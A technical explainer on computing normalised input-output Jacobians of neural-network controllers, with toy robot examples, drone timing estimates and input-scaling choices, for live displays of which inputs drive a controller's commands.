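# Normalised Jacobians as a live display of which inputs drive a neural-network controller

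## What a controller's Jacobian is and what question it answers

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a household thermostat, it is one rule about temperature. In a growing number of robots, it is a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers (its weights) set by training. Such a network may steer or balance a machine very well, but an engineer who inspects it finds only weights rather than a readable rule.

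The network's input-output Jacobian is a partial remedy. It is a table of derivatives, one for each command-input pair, that measure how strongly the command would change if the input changed slightly. A computer can recompute the table each time the controller acts, rescale the entries so that metres and radians are comparable, and display the result, called a normalised Jacobian, on a screen. A viewer can then see which inputs the controller would react to at that moment.

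### A robot that follows a path

A small car-like robot has to follow a line across a field. Many times a second it estimates four numbers: its lateral error y, which is its distance in metres to the left of the path; its heading error θ, the angle in radians it points to the left of the path's direction; the path's curvature c, in 1/m and positive for a left-hand bend; and its speed v, in metres per second. These inputs make up the observation, from which the controller computes its action, here a single steering angle δ, in radians and positive to the left. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train controllers by trial and error, call the controller a policy. Hill, Lucet and Lenain (2020) simulated a similar robot in *A New Neural Network Feature Importance Method*, but their network set the gains of a steering law, not the steering angle itself.

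One round of observing and acting is a time step. The steering moves the robot, the movement changes the next observation, and that observation changes the next steering angle. Engineers call this a closed loop. The sequence of states, observations and actions over one run is a trajectory.

A real network is too large to print, but a toy one with made-up weights and two hidden units will do:

h₁ = max(0, 0.2y + θ − 1.2c + 2)

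h₂ = max(0, y − 0.25v)

δ = 2 − h₁ − 0.8h₂

The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. In ordinary driving h₁ is always positive. The unit h₂ switches on only when the robot has strayed well to the left, and it must stray further at higher speeds. A sensible controller would have a matching unit for the right. With y = 0.3 m, θ = 0.1 rad, c = 0.05 per metre and v = 2 m/s, h₁ is 2.10, h₂ is zero and the steering angle is −0.10 rad, about 6 degrees to the right.

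### Reading one entry

The Jacobian J has one row for each action and one column for each input. Its entry Jᵢⱼ = ∂aᵢ/∂xⱼ is the derivative of action i with respect to input j, taken at the current observation. The Jacobian is useful because a small change dx in the observation changes the action by about J dx.

For the toy robot at the observation above, J is the single row (−0.2, −1.0, 1.2, 0). The entry for lateral error is −0.2 radians per metre. The minus sign means that a robot further to the left steers further to the right, as it should. An extra 5 cm of lateral error changes the steering by 0.01 rad, a little over half a degree. The size of the entry depends on the units. If lateral error were measured in centimetres, the entry would be −0.002 for the same robot. The entries of −0.2 for lateral error and 1.2 for curvature therefore don't show that curvature matters six times as much.

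The effects of several small changes add up. If lateral error grows by 0.05 m and heading error by 0.02 rad, the rule predicts a change of −0.01 − 0.02 = −0.03 rad, and the network's output does change by that amount, to −0.13 rad. For large changes, the rule can be wrong. If the robot is 0.8 m from the path instead of 0.3 m, the rule predicts a steering angle of −0.20 rad, but the network outputs −0.44 rad because h₂ switches on between those two distances.

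### Gain matrices are Jacobians

Control engineers have looked at tables like this for decades in the form of gain matrices. A linear controller has the form u = −Kx, where x is the vector of inputs (usually errors), u is the vector of commands and K is a matrix of fixed numbers called gains. The derivative of u with respect to x is −K for every x, so anyone who inspects K to see what the controller responds to is reading its Jacobian with the signs flipped.

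Mason, Rotella and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing and Walking Using Full Dynamics LQR Control With Contact Constraints*, did so for the legs of a hydraulic humanoid. Their controller sets the joint torques to τ = τ₀ − Kx, where τ₀ holds the robot up against gravity, x is the error in the robot's state and K is the matrix of gains. They obtained K from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that approximates the robot's equations of motion with linear ones around a chosen pose and finds the gains with the best trade-off between error and effort. They plotted K as a grid for several poses. Entries on the diagonal relate each joint's torque to its own error, and entries off the diagonal relate it to errors in other joints. A purely diagonal grid would mean that each joint corrects only its own error.

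With both feet on the ground, the grid had large off-diagonal entries because the whole lower body worked together to balance. With one foot lifted, the joints of the supporting leg stayed coupled, while the swinging leg's part of the grid became nearly diagonal, apart from some coupling at the hip that helped correct errors in the body's position. The gains changed a great deal when the robot lifted a foot but barely changed when it shifted sideways over its feet.

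This suggested that one matrix for each contact situation might be enough, and a tracking test on the real robot supported the idea. In a slow side-to-side sway, controllers with one, three and five matrices all had errors of 8.2 to 8.3 cm along one horizontal axis; in a faster sway the errors were 2.9, 5.5 and 2.9 cm. Using more matrices did not reduce the error in either case. Mason and colleagues remark that controllers which output torques without an explicit feedback matrix do not readily allow this kind of inspection. A neural network is such a controller, but its Jacobian provides the feedback matrix.

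### A different matrix at every observation

The humanoid needed only a handful of matrices, which an engineer could study at a desk. Some learned controllers are nearly as convenient. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) built a network that takes only the reference motion a robot should imitate and outputs a gain matrix Kₜ, which multiplies the robot's measured state. Since Kₜ does not depend on that state, the Jacobian of the action with respect to the state is exactly Kₜ. For a four-legged Spot robot, they computed all the matrices in advance and switched between them 15 times a second. Every Jacobian of the run was therefore available before the robot moved, and a live display would have added no new information.

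An ordinary network offers no such list. Its Jacobian depends on the observation, and the observation depends on what happens to the robot. The toy controller has two matrices, and which one applies is a matter of where the robot is:

| Input | Entry at y = 0.3 m | Entry at y = 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral error (rad per m) | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Heading error (rad per rad) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Curvature (rad per 1/m) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
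| Speed (rad per m/s) | 0 | 0.2 |

Half a metre further out, the response to lateral error is five times as strong, and speed, which had no effect on the steering, now affects it.

*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case. A ReLU network divides the space of observations into regions. Within each region, the same hidden units are on, and the action is a fixed matrix times the observation, plus a constant. The matrix is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the units that are off removed. Control engineers build something similar by hand in gain scheduling, where they prepare several linear controllers and switch between them as conditions change.

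Cohan and colleagues trained policies with 32 to 192 hidden units on four simulated walking and swimming tasks and counted the borders between linear regions that the trajectories crossed. The density of regions grew roughly in proportion to the number of units. Along the final policy's trajectory in the HalfCheetah running task, the number of crossings rose by only about 50% from the start of training to the end. On a live display of a ReLU controller, the Jacobian's entries should therefore stay constant within a region and jump at its border, and a larger network should produce more jumps. With smooth activation functions, the entries change gradually instead. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) describes the same idea in control engineering terms, where each input is an operating point with its own linear model and repeating the analysis at many inputs gives a family of these models.

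Designers can set the controller's Jacobian at one chosen state. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) describes controllers that subtract the network's Jacobian at the target state and put the LQR solution in its place. The controller's Jacobian at the target is then exactly the LQR gain, which guarantees that the system settles there after a small disturbance. Away from the target, the Jacobian can differ and has to be computed again at each state.

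Large entries in the Jacobian turn small fluctuations in the measurements into large changes in the command. When Xie and colleagues penalised the squared size of the Jacobian while training a standard network to make a simulated humanoid walk, the share of the control signal's energy above 10 Hz, which is faster than people usually move, fell from 8.8% to 2.1%. For a backflip, it fell from 26.6% to 4.0%.

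### Three meanings of "importance"

Feature importance can be any number meant to measure how much an input matters to an output, so calling an input important because its Jacobian entry is large is ambiguous. People use the term for at least three different questions, and each has a different answer for the toy robot at its original position, 0.3 m from the path.

A controller's Jacobian shows which inputs would change its current action if they changed slightly. A small change in lateral error, heading error or curvature would change the steering, but a small change in speed would not.

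*What made this action differ from another?* Answering this requires a second observation for comparison, called a reference input or baseline. Suppose the baseline is the same robot at the same speed, on a straight path and aligned with it, where the network outputs zero. Attribution then divides the actual action of −0.10 rad among the inputs, giving −0.06 to lateral error, −0.10 to heading error and +0.06 to curvature. If the actual path had also been straight, curvature would get no credit, because it would be the same in both observations. But the action's derivative with respect to curvature would still be 1.2, so the wheels would turn as soon as a bend began.

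*What does the controller need to do its task?* Speed is one input it needs, but the Jacobian doesn't show this either, because the derivative with respect to speed is zero here. If the speed sensor were disconnected, so that the network always read v = 0, h₂ would turn on whenever the robot was even slightly left of the path. At 0.3 m, the steering angle would be −0.34 rad instead of −0.10 rad, and the robot would overcorrect every drift to the left.

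Much of the literature mixes these up. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022), a paper on a software package for analysing small networks, lists ten techniques for extracting information of this kind, including partial derivatives. Two others rebuild the network with inputs added or removed one by one and track the error, which gives evidence about which inputs the network needs. Garson's method, from 1991, multiplies the absolute values of the weights that lead from an input to the output. It uses no observations, so it would give the same result at every time step of a run. None of these techniques is wrong, but a reader who uses one to answer a question that belongs to another will sometimes be badly misled.

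### Where the method came from

By the early 1990s, researchers were differentiating small networks with respect to their inputs, mainly to find inputs they could remove. In *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Zurada (1994) wanted to remove irrelevant measurements from models of chip fabrication. A paper by Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete, appended to that report, gives the sensitivity matrix of a network with one hidden layer as S = O′WY′V, where V and W hold the weights of the hidden and output layers and Y′ and O′ hold the slopes of the activation functions. The paper points out that each example has its own matrix, because the slopes depend on the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

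The paper then pools those matrices over the training set to decide which inputs can be removed. Each matrix shows which inputs would change the output at that moment. Pooling them helps estimate which inputs the network needs, but the estimate depends on which situations the data cover. If the toy robot never strayed more than half a metre during a test at 2 m/s, the pooled derivative for speed would be exactly zero.

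Networks that predict almost equally well can have very different derivatives. This contradicts a bolder claim that Pizarroso and colleagues make for the method, that a network that predicts well enough will have the same derivatives however it was built and trained. Adding a ripple of 0.001 sin(1000y) to the toy controller changes the steering by at most a thousandth of a radian, too little to notice, but it changes the derivative with respect to lateral error by up to 1 radian per metre, five times the original entry. The Jacobian describes the particular network in use, and may be a poor guide to the task.

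By the late 2000s the aim had shifted from pruning inputs to explaining single decisions. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined an explanation as the gradient of a class probability at one data point, and used it to show, for example, how a classifier tells a handwritten 2 from an 8. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to large image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. The paper treated a deep network as linear near one image, so that the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel takes the place of the weight. One backward pass gives all of these derivatives. Their absolute values, drawn as a picture, form a saliency map, which shows the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most.

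These pixels tended to lie on the object. In a 2013 competition, boxes drawn from the maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although the network was trained without any boxes.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) extended this use of derivatives to controllers in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained agents to play Atari video games. A joystick move is a choice from a short list and has no derivative, so they differentiated the scores used to make that choice. Their network computes one score for how promising the situation is (the value) and one for how much better each move is than the alternatives (the advantage). They overlaid the absolute values of the derivatives on the game screen in red.

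In the driving game Enduro, the map for the value was bright along the road, especially near the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The map for the advantage was faint on an empty road and bright when a car was directly ahead, which is when the choice between left and right matters. A live display for a robot is meant to show this kind of change from one moment to the next. For a continuous command such as a steering angle, one can differentiate the action itself instead of a score.

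Wang and colleagues wrote that the network "pays attention" to the road, and others after them also read a lot into such pictures. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on various kinds of saliency map. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental evidence. Of the 21 based on Jacobian maps, 19 included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and none of those explanations was tested separately.

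## Computing the Jacobian within the control cycle

Some controllers issue several hundred commands a second, and computing the derivatives for a live display must not delay any of them. This is fairly easy for a small network, because much of the data needed is already in memory once the controller has computed its action.

### A product of weights and slopes

A feedforward network passes the observation through a series of layers. Layer k multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a constant vector bₖ, and applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU or tanh, to each number:

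zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

hₖ = φ(zₖ)

Here h₀ is the observation x. If hₖ₋₁ changes slightly, by dhₖ₋₁, then zₖ changes by Wₖdhₖ₋₁. Each unit passes on its part of that change multiplied by the slope of its activation function at the current zₖ. With these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix Dₖ and zeros elsewhere, the change in the layer's output is DₖWₖdhₖ₋₁. Moon chains these steps from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers and no activation function on its output, the result is

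J = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

The toy robot's network has only one hidden layer, so its Jacobian is W₂D₁W₁. The rows of W₁ are (0.2, 1, −1.2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −0.25), and W₂ is (−1, −0.8). At 0.3 m from the path, h₁ is on and h₂ is off, so the slopes are 1 and 0. The product is −1 times the first row of W₁, or (−0.2, −1.0, 1.2, 0), as before. At 0.8 m both slopes are 1, which adds −0.8 times the second row and gives (−1.0, −1.0, 1.2, 0.2).

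The constants bₖ drop out of the product, but they still help determine which units are on. The slopes cost almost nothing to find. A ReLU's slope is 1 or 0, and the slope of tanh is 1 − h², where h is the unit's output. The whole calculation fits in a few lines:

```
# forward pass: compute the action and keep the slopes
h = observation
for k = 1 to number of hidden layers:
    z    = W[k] * h + b[k]
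    D[k] = slope of the activation at z   # ReLU: 1 if z > 0, else 0
    h    = activation(z)
action = W_out * h + b_out

# backward pass: one row of J for each action
J = W_out
for k = number of hidden layers down to 1:
    multiply column i of J by D[k][i], for every i
    J = J * W[k]
```

### Forward mode, reverse mode and finite differences

The pseudocode multiplies the matrices starting from the output end. Starting from the input end gives the same Jacobian but requires a different amount of computation.

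Forward mode multiplies from the input end. Each pass follows a small change in one input through the layers and produces one column of J, so a full Jacobian takes one pass per input (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). Reverse mode, which includes the backpropagation used in training, starts from one action and produces one row. The time for a full Jacobian therefore grows with the number of inputs in forward mode and with the number of outputs in reverse mode (*Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, 2014).

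Most controllers have more inputs than actions, which favours reverse mode. But reverse mode has to store intermediate results, so it can lose its advantage when the two numbers are close. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) notes that forward mode can then be faster because it requires less bookkeeping in general-purpose software. Forward mode is also the better choice when a viewer wants only one column, such as the response of all the motors to an error in height.

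According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), computing the gradient of a single output often takes 4 to 5 times as much computation as evaluating the function. That figure is for programs in general. In a trained network the weights are constants, so each weight requires one multiplication in the forward pass and at most one in the backward pass. Computing one row of the Jacobian therefore takes about as many multiplications as one forward pass.

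Finite differences need no derivative code. The central-difference version runs the controller twice for each input, once with the input raised by a small step ε and once with it lowered by ε, and divides the difference between the two actions by 2ε. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) notes that the computation grows with the number of inputs and that rounding makes the results inexact. In 32-bit arithmetic, an output between 1 and 2 carries a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With ε = 10⁻⁶, this rounding error alone can put the derivative off by 0.06.

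A larger step reduces the rounding error but may cross the border between two linear regions. If the toy robot is 0.49 m from the path at 2 m/s, the derivative with respect to lateral error is −0.2. A central difference with a step of 0.02 m reaches past 0.5 m, where h₂ turns on, and returns −0.4, which is not the derivative in either region. Finite differences are still a good way to check new derivative code if the observation is well away from any border.

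### Timing on a flight controller

*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) adds a small neural network to PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot. The network replaced PX4's usual chain of position, velocity and attitude controllers and set the four motors of a 1.2 kg quadcopter directly. It has 15 inputs, ReLU layers of 64 and 32 units, and 4 outputs. It ran on a 460 MHz Cortex-M7 microcontroller 650 times a second, once for each new angular velocity measurement.

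A forward pass takes 15 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 3,136 multiplications. The Jacobian has 4 × 15 = 60 entries. Computing it from the output end takes 4 × 32 × 64 + 4 × 64 × 15 = 12,032 multiplications. The ReLU slopes add none, because applying one only means keeping or deleting a column. Computing the Jacobian from the input end takes 32 × 64 × 15 + 4 × 32 × 15 = 32,640 multiplications. Central differences need 30 forward passes.

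Hegre and colleagues measured 93.4 µs for the forward pass and 137.6 µs for the whole control loop, including the preparation of inputs and outputs. At 650 Hz, a new cycle starts every 1,538 µs. The times for the Jacobian in this table are estimates, which assume that a multiplication takes as long there as it does in the forward pass:

| Calculation | Multiplications | Time | Part of one cycle |
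|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 3,136 | 93.4 µs (measured) | 6% |
| Jacobian, reverse order | 12,032 | about 360 µs | 23% |
| Jacobian, forward order | 32,640 | about 970 µs | 63% |
| Jacobian, central differences | 94,080 | about 2,800 µs | 182% |

These estimates are rough. The measured forward pass takes nearly 14 processor cycles per multiplication, so much of that time is probably overhead, and hand-written code might be considerably faster. Such code could also skip the units that are off. If half the units in each layer were off, the reverse-order product would need only 3,968 multiplications, slightly more than the forward pass.

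Even without that saving, the control loop and a reverse-order Jacobian would together take about 500 µs, a third of the cycle. By this estimate the board could compute a new Jacobian for every command, as long as its other work, such as estimating the drone's position, left enough time. A live display doesn't need 650 updates a second, and at 30 the Jacobian would take about 1% of the processor's time.

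The computation also fits in the module's 50 kB of working memory. The largest intermediate matrix in reverse order has 4 × 64 entries and takes 1 kB, and the on-off states of all 96 hidden units take 12 bytes.

### On board or on the ground

The software is the harder part of computing the Jacobian on board. According to PX4's *TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM)* page, the autopilot runs the network through an inference library, and the module loads only the three operations that a forward pass requires, so a developer would have to write the backward pass separately. If the library doesn't expose the hidden units, the new code would also have to repeat the forward pass, which would take an estimated 93 µs more.

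Finite differences would avoid this, since they only call the existing network with altered inputs. Thirty calls don't fit into one cycle, but the module could save one observation and test one input per cycle. That would add two calls, or about 190 µs, to each cycle and complete a Jacobian every 15 cycles, about 43 times a second. All its columns would use the same observation, and the display would lag by about 23 ms.

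Another option is to train a second network to output the derivatives. *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC* (Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe, 2024) does this for a cart that swings up and balances a pole. Its controller is a network that imitates an optimiser too slow for a cheap microcontroller. A second network outputs the derivatives of the optimiser's command with respect to physical parameters such as mass and friction, and the controller uses them to correct its command for a different cart. The controller runs in under 2 ms on a 170 MHz chip, and with the correction it worked on two real carts where the uncorrected network failed. This method makes sense when exact derivatives are slow to compute, but those of a small network are quick to compute, and using a second network to display them would add error.

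The simplest arrangement is usually to send the observation to the ground and compute the Jacobian there, on a laptop with a copy of the weights. The observation is 15 numbers, or 60 bytes, and the Jacobian is 240 bytes. At 30 updates a second, the observations take 1.8 kB/s and the Jacobians would take 7.2 kB/s, before packet overhead. A serial radio link at 57,600 baud, a common setting on small drones, carries at most 5.8 kB/s, which is enough for the observations but not for the Jacobians.

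PX4 can already log enough data to recompute every Jacobian after a flight. PX4's *NeuralControl (UORB message)* describes a message that holds the network's 15 inputs, its 4 outputs and the time each calculation took. It lists only the logger as a subscriber, and PX4's *Neural Network Module* page adds that the user has to switch on debug logging to save the messages. For a live view, a developer would have to add the message to the telemetry stream.

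Radio links also lose data. PX4's *RAPTOR* page, about a different neural controller, warns that sending target positions to the drone by telemetry is unreliable, even over WiFi. Lost data is less serious for the display than for flight control, where a missing target can affect the flight, because a missing observation only leaves the display briefly out of date. On-board computation is worthwhile when something on the drone uses the Jacobian, such as an alarm that must work without a radio link.

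### Choosing the inputs and outputs

The network's inputs are rarely the raw sensor readings, so the derivative depends on whether it is taken with respect to the raw reading or the processed value. If a filter sets its output at each step to 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the new reading, the derivative of the action with respect to the raw reading is a tenth of the derivative with respect to the filtered value. The raw derivative shows how the controller would react to a sudden jump in the sensor at this step, and the filtered one shows how it would react to a change that had lasted long enough to pass through the filter. For most displays the filtered value is more useful, because it is closer to the physical quantity. If the software also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, the derivative with respect to the physical quantity is the network's derivative divided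 by that standard deviation, before any separate scaling to make different quantities comparable.

The columns of the PX4 network's Jacobian are easy to mislabel. According to PX4's *Neural Networks* page, the 15 inputs are the position error (3 numbers), the first two rows of the drone's rotation matrix (6), its linear velocity (3) and its angular velocity (3). PX4 measures along north, east and down, but the software converts everything to east, north and up before it reaches the network. The first column therefore belongs to the eastward position error, and someone who labels it "north" will mistake the influence of eastward error for that of northward error.

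The six rotation entries can't change one at a time, because the result would no longer be a rotation. The chain rule converts their derivatives into derivatives with respect to angles, which a person can read. When the drone is level and its axes line up with the map's, a small turn to the left raises the first entry of the second row and lowers the second entry of the first row by the same amount. The derivative with respect to yaw, the drone's heading, is therefore the Jacobian column for the first of these entries minus the column for the second. Outputs can be combined in the same way. Adding the Jacobian's four motor rows gives the response of the total thrust, which is easier to follow than four separate motors.

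Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice for a humanoid robot in *Latent Jacobian Steer*. Their controller sets 29 joint targets 50 times a second, based on its recent observations and a command of 256 numbers, which it first rescales to a fixed length of 16. They differentiated through this rescaling and the scaling of the outputs, and held the recent observations constant. The resulting 29 × 256 Jacobian correctly gives zero for any change that only lengthens the command, because the rescaling undoes that change.

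Many policies end with a tanh function that keeps the action between −1 and 1. The derivative after the tanh is the derivative before it multiplied by 1 − a², where a is the action. At a = 0.99 this factor is about 0.02. The derivative after the tanh should be the default because it describes the command that reaches the motor. The same applies to clipping, which makes the derivative exactly zero at the limit, so a strongly driven action can look unresponsive. Keeping the derivative from before the tanh or clipping as well takes no extra computation, because the backward pass already computes it.

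Reinforcement learning often trains a policy that samples its action from a normal distribution. The network supplies the mean μ and sometimes the standard deviation σ, and the action is μ + σε, where ε is random noise. If σ depends on the observation, the derivative of the sampled action includes a term with ε, so it fluctuates from step to step even when the robot is still. Most deployed controllers use the mean as the action, and for these μ is the right quantity to differentiate. If the controller samples its actions, differentiating μ still gives a steadier display, but it shows only how the average action responds to the inputs.

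When the controller chooses from a short list, the network computes a score called a logit for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the derivative of a single logit may reflect something that has no effect on the choice. The derivatives of the probabilities don't have this problem, but they become very small when one probability is close to 1. With two options and logits of 5 and 0, the preferred option has a probability of 99.3%, and the derivative of that probability is only 0.0066 times the derivative of the difference between the logits. It is usually best to show the derivative of the difference between the chosen option's logit and the runner-up's, which remains informative when the probability is close to 1 and excludes anything common to both logits.

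A ReLU has no single slope at the exact point where it switches on. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, note that any value from 0 to 1 gives a valid generalised derivative there. When the toy robot is exactly 0.5 m from the path at 2 m/s, the entry for lateral error can therefore be anything from −1.0 to −0.2. The pseudocode above uses a slope of 0 and gives −0.2. Observations rarely land on such a point, so the choice of slope matters less than using the same convention in the display and any offline check.

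### Controllers with memory

A recurrent controller stores a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Its action aₜ depends on the current observation xₜ and the previous hidden state sₜ₋₁, so it has two Jacobians: ∂aₜ/∂xₜ, with the hidden state held constant, and ∂aₜ/∂sₜ₋₁, with the observation held constant.

Showing only the derivative with respect to the current input can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a controller has a single memory value, sₜ = 0.9sₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ, and its action is aₜ = −sₜ. The derivative with respect to the current input is −0.1, but if the input rises by 1 and stays there, the action eventually falls by 1, ten times as much. Finding the effect of an observation from k steps ago requires multiplying by the derivative of the memory update, here 0.9, once for each step since then. The derivative for the observation from ten steps ago is therefore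 −0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about −0.035.

A real controller's memory may hold something quite different from a running average. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a recurrent network with 2,084 parameters that flew ten different quadcopters, from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. Within milliseconds of the network taking control, its memory reflects properties of the vehicle, such as the thrust-to-weight ratio. Two drones with the same observation can therefore have different Jacobians. The memory's entries have no physical names, so a display can at best combine them into one bar marked "memory" or trace them back to past observations.

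Memory also complicates computing the Jacobian on the ground. The laptop's copy of the network has to receive every observation from the moment the controller starts, because one lost packet leaves it with a different hidden state from the drone's. Sending the drone's hidden state with each observation solves this.

### Implicit networks

In an implicit network, the hidden units feed back into one another within a single time step, so no sequence of layers leads from the observation to the action. Calafiore and El Ghaoui study controllers of this kind. With x for the observation and a for the action, their equations are

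η = φ(Wη + Ux + b)

a = Kx + Vη + d

where η holds the hidden units and the other letters, apart from φ, stand for trained weights and constants. The computer has to solve the first equation for η at every step. To find the Jacobian, they differentiate both sides, which gives dη = D(W dη + U dx), where D again holds the activation slopes. Solving for dη and substituting it into the second equation gives

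J = K + V(I − DW)⁻¹DU

The inverse accounts for the feedback among the hidden units. For a single hidden unit that is on, with W = 0.5, U = 1, V = −1 and K = 0, the derivative is −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2. Ignoring the feedback would give −1. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that η is unique and the inverse exists if the activation slopes never exceed 1 and the largest eigenvalue of W, with its entries replaced by their absolute values, is below 1. An ordinary layered network meets the condition on W because its hidden units have no feedback, and the formula then reduces to the product of weights and slopes. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also give a reverse-mode version for large networks, which solves one equation of the same type for each output instead of computing the inverse.

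### Cameras and diffusion policies

For robots that work from camera images, the full Jacobian becomes too large to compute or to look at. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) examines robot-arm controllers that predict future video and future actions together. The controllers start from random noise and refine it into a plan in ten steps, as diffusion image generators do. Each plan covers 32 time steps with 7 numbers each, or 224 outputs. A separate vision network supplies part of the input, using 401,408 numbers to describe the images from two cameras. The full Jacobian would have about 90 million entries.

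The paper estimates only how strongly each area of each image affects each group of actions. It divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid, so that each cell contains 4,096 of the input numbers, and sorts the outputs into translation, rotation and gripper movements. For one cell with inputs F and one group with d outputs a, the quantity of interest is the size of that block of the Jacobian, ‖∂a/∂F‖/√d, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The estimate is

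ŝ = [ (1/R) Σᵣ ‖∂(zᵣᵀa)/∂F‖² ]^½

Each of the R probes zᵣ is a random vector of d numbers, each either +1/√d or −1/√d. It combines the d outputs into a single number, and one backward pass gives the derivatives of that number with respect to all 98 cells.

Suppose a group has two outputs, with gradients (3, 0) and (1, 2). The squared entries add up to 14, so the true value is √(14/2) = √7, or about 2.65. A probe with equal signs adds the gradients, giving a squared size of 10 after dividing by the number of outputs. A probe with opposite signs subtracts them and gives 4. These average to 7, the square of the true value, because the terms that mix the two gradients cancel out. A single probe would give either 3.16 or 2, so the estimate needs several. The paper used 8 for most of the situations it studied and 16 for one. With 8 probes for each of the three groups, 24 backward passes replace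 the 224 needed for a full Jacobian.

The derivatives are computed back through all ten refinement steps, with the random noise held constant. If the noise changed between two updates, the display could change even if the scene had not. The paper also held constant a second description of the same images, which the controller receives from its video model. A real change in the scene would alter both descriptions, so the estimate covers only one of the two routes from camera to action. The estimate also has no sign, so a bright cell shows that the planned movement depends on that part of the image, but not which way the arm would move.

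The paper's measurements come from nine recorded moments, not live operation, and each backward pass goes through a large model ten times. A live version would be much slower than for the drone, but it would need fewer updates. In some of the paper's tests, the robot carried out ten steps of a plan before making a new one, and the Jacobian of a plan doesn't change while the robot is following it.

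## Putting inputs and actions on a common scale

The size of a Jacobian entry depends on its units, so the entries in a row must share a scale before anyone can rank them. Engineers and researchers use several scales, and the choice can affect which input ranks highest.

To illustrate the problem, suppose that at one moment a robot's steering controller (not the toy network above) has derivatives of −0.10 rad per metre of lateral error, −0.80 rad per radian of heading error and 0.02 rad per m/s of speed. Their absolute values add up to 0.92. Each input's share of the action is its percentage of that sum, which is 87% for heading error, 11% for lateral error and 2% for speed.

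If heading error were measured in degrees instead of radians, the derivative with respect to it would be −0.014 rad per degree, and the shares would be 75% for lateral error, 15% for speed and 10% for heading error. If heading error were in radians and lateral error in centimetres, lateral error would have the smallest share, at 0.1%.

Pizarroso and colleagues warn that derivatives can mislead for this reason unless the inputs are normalised. Raw units also make derivatives hard to plot, and Hill and colleagues had to cut their plots midway because of outliers. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), on industrial compressed-air systems, averages the absolute derivative for each input over many sampled states. The formula has no scaling term, so its ranking applies only to the inputs in the form the policy receives them.

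### Choosing a scale for each input

The remedy is to choose an amount of change sⱼ for each input and multiply the derivative by it:

Nᵢⱼ = Jᵢⱼ sⱼ

The result has the units of the action. It is roughly how far the action would move if input j changed by sⱼ and the other inputs stayed the same.

A common choice for sⱼ is the input's standard deviation over normal operation, σⱼ. The entries then show which input would move the action most if each changed by a typical amount. If the standard deviations are 0.5 m for lateral error, 0.05 rad for heading error and 1 m/s for speed, the entries are −0.05, −0.04 and 0.02 rad, and the shares are 45%, 36% and 18%.

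In a closed loop, an input's standard deviation depends partly on the controller. If a second controller responded twice as strongly to lateral error and thereby halved the error's standard deviation, the normalised entry would still be −0.05 rad, and the display would not show the difference. An input that the controller regulates very well can look unimportant because it hardly varies.

Scaling the inputs one at a time also ignores correlations between them. If the three inputs varied independently, the steering's standard deviation would be about √(0.05² + 0.04² + 0.02²) = 0.067 rad. But a robot to the left of its path usually points back to the right. With a correlation of −0.8 between the two errors, their effects partly cancel, reducing the standard deviation to 0.036 rad. The general formula for the variance is JCJᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

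Another choice is the full range, sⱼ = maxⱼ − minⱼ. MathWorks' *Specify Scale Factors* recommends dividing each signal by its range when setting up a predictive controller, so that all signals are dimensionless and of similar size. Scaling a Jacobian by these ranges shows which input has the most influence over its full range. With ranges of 4 m, 0.6 rad and 3 m/s, the entries are −0.40, −0.48 and 0.06 rad, and heading error has the largest share, 51%.

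These entries should not be read as predicted steering changes, because a derivative taken at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a 4 m change. Their sizes add up to 0.94 rad, which is more than most steering systems can turn. The range depends on the two most extreme readings in the data. If one GPS glitch stretched the range of lateral error to 40 m, lateral error's share would rise from 43% to 88%. It is safer to replace the range with the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles.

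Control engineers often scale a variable by the largest change that they expect or can tolerate. In *Multivariable Feedback Control*, Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) divide a disturbance by the largest change they expect, and a control error by the largest error they allow. When the limits differ in the two directions, they use the larger one for a disturbance and the smaller one for an allowed error. If the robot normally drives at 2 m/s but may drive at anything from 1 to 4 m/s, the scale for speed is 2 m/s, because speed can rise by 2 m/s but fall by only 1 m/s. If the specification allows 1 m of lateral error and 0.2 rad of heading error, the entries are −0.10, −0.16 and 0.04 rad.

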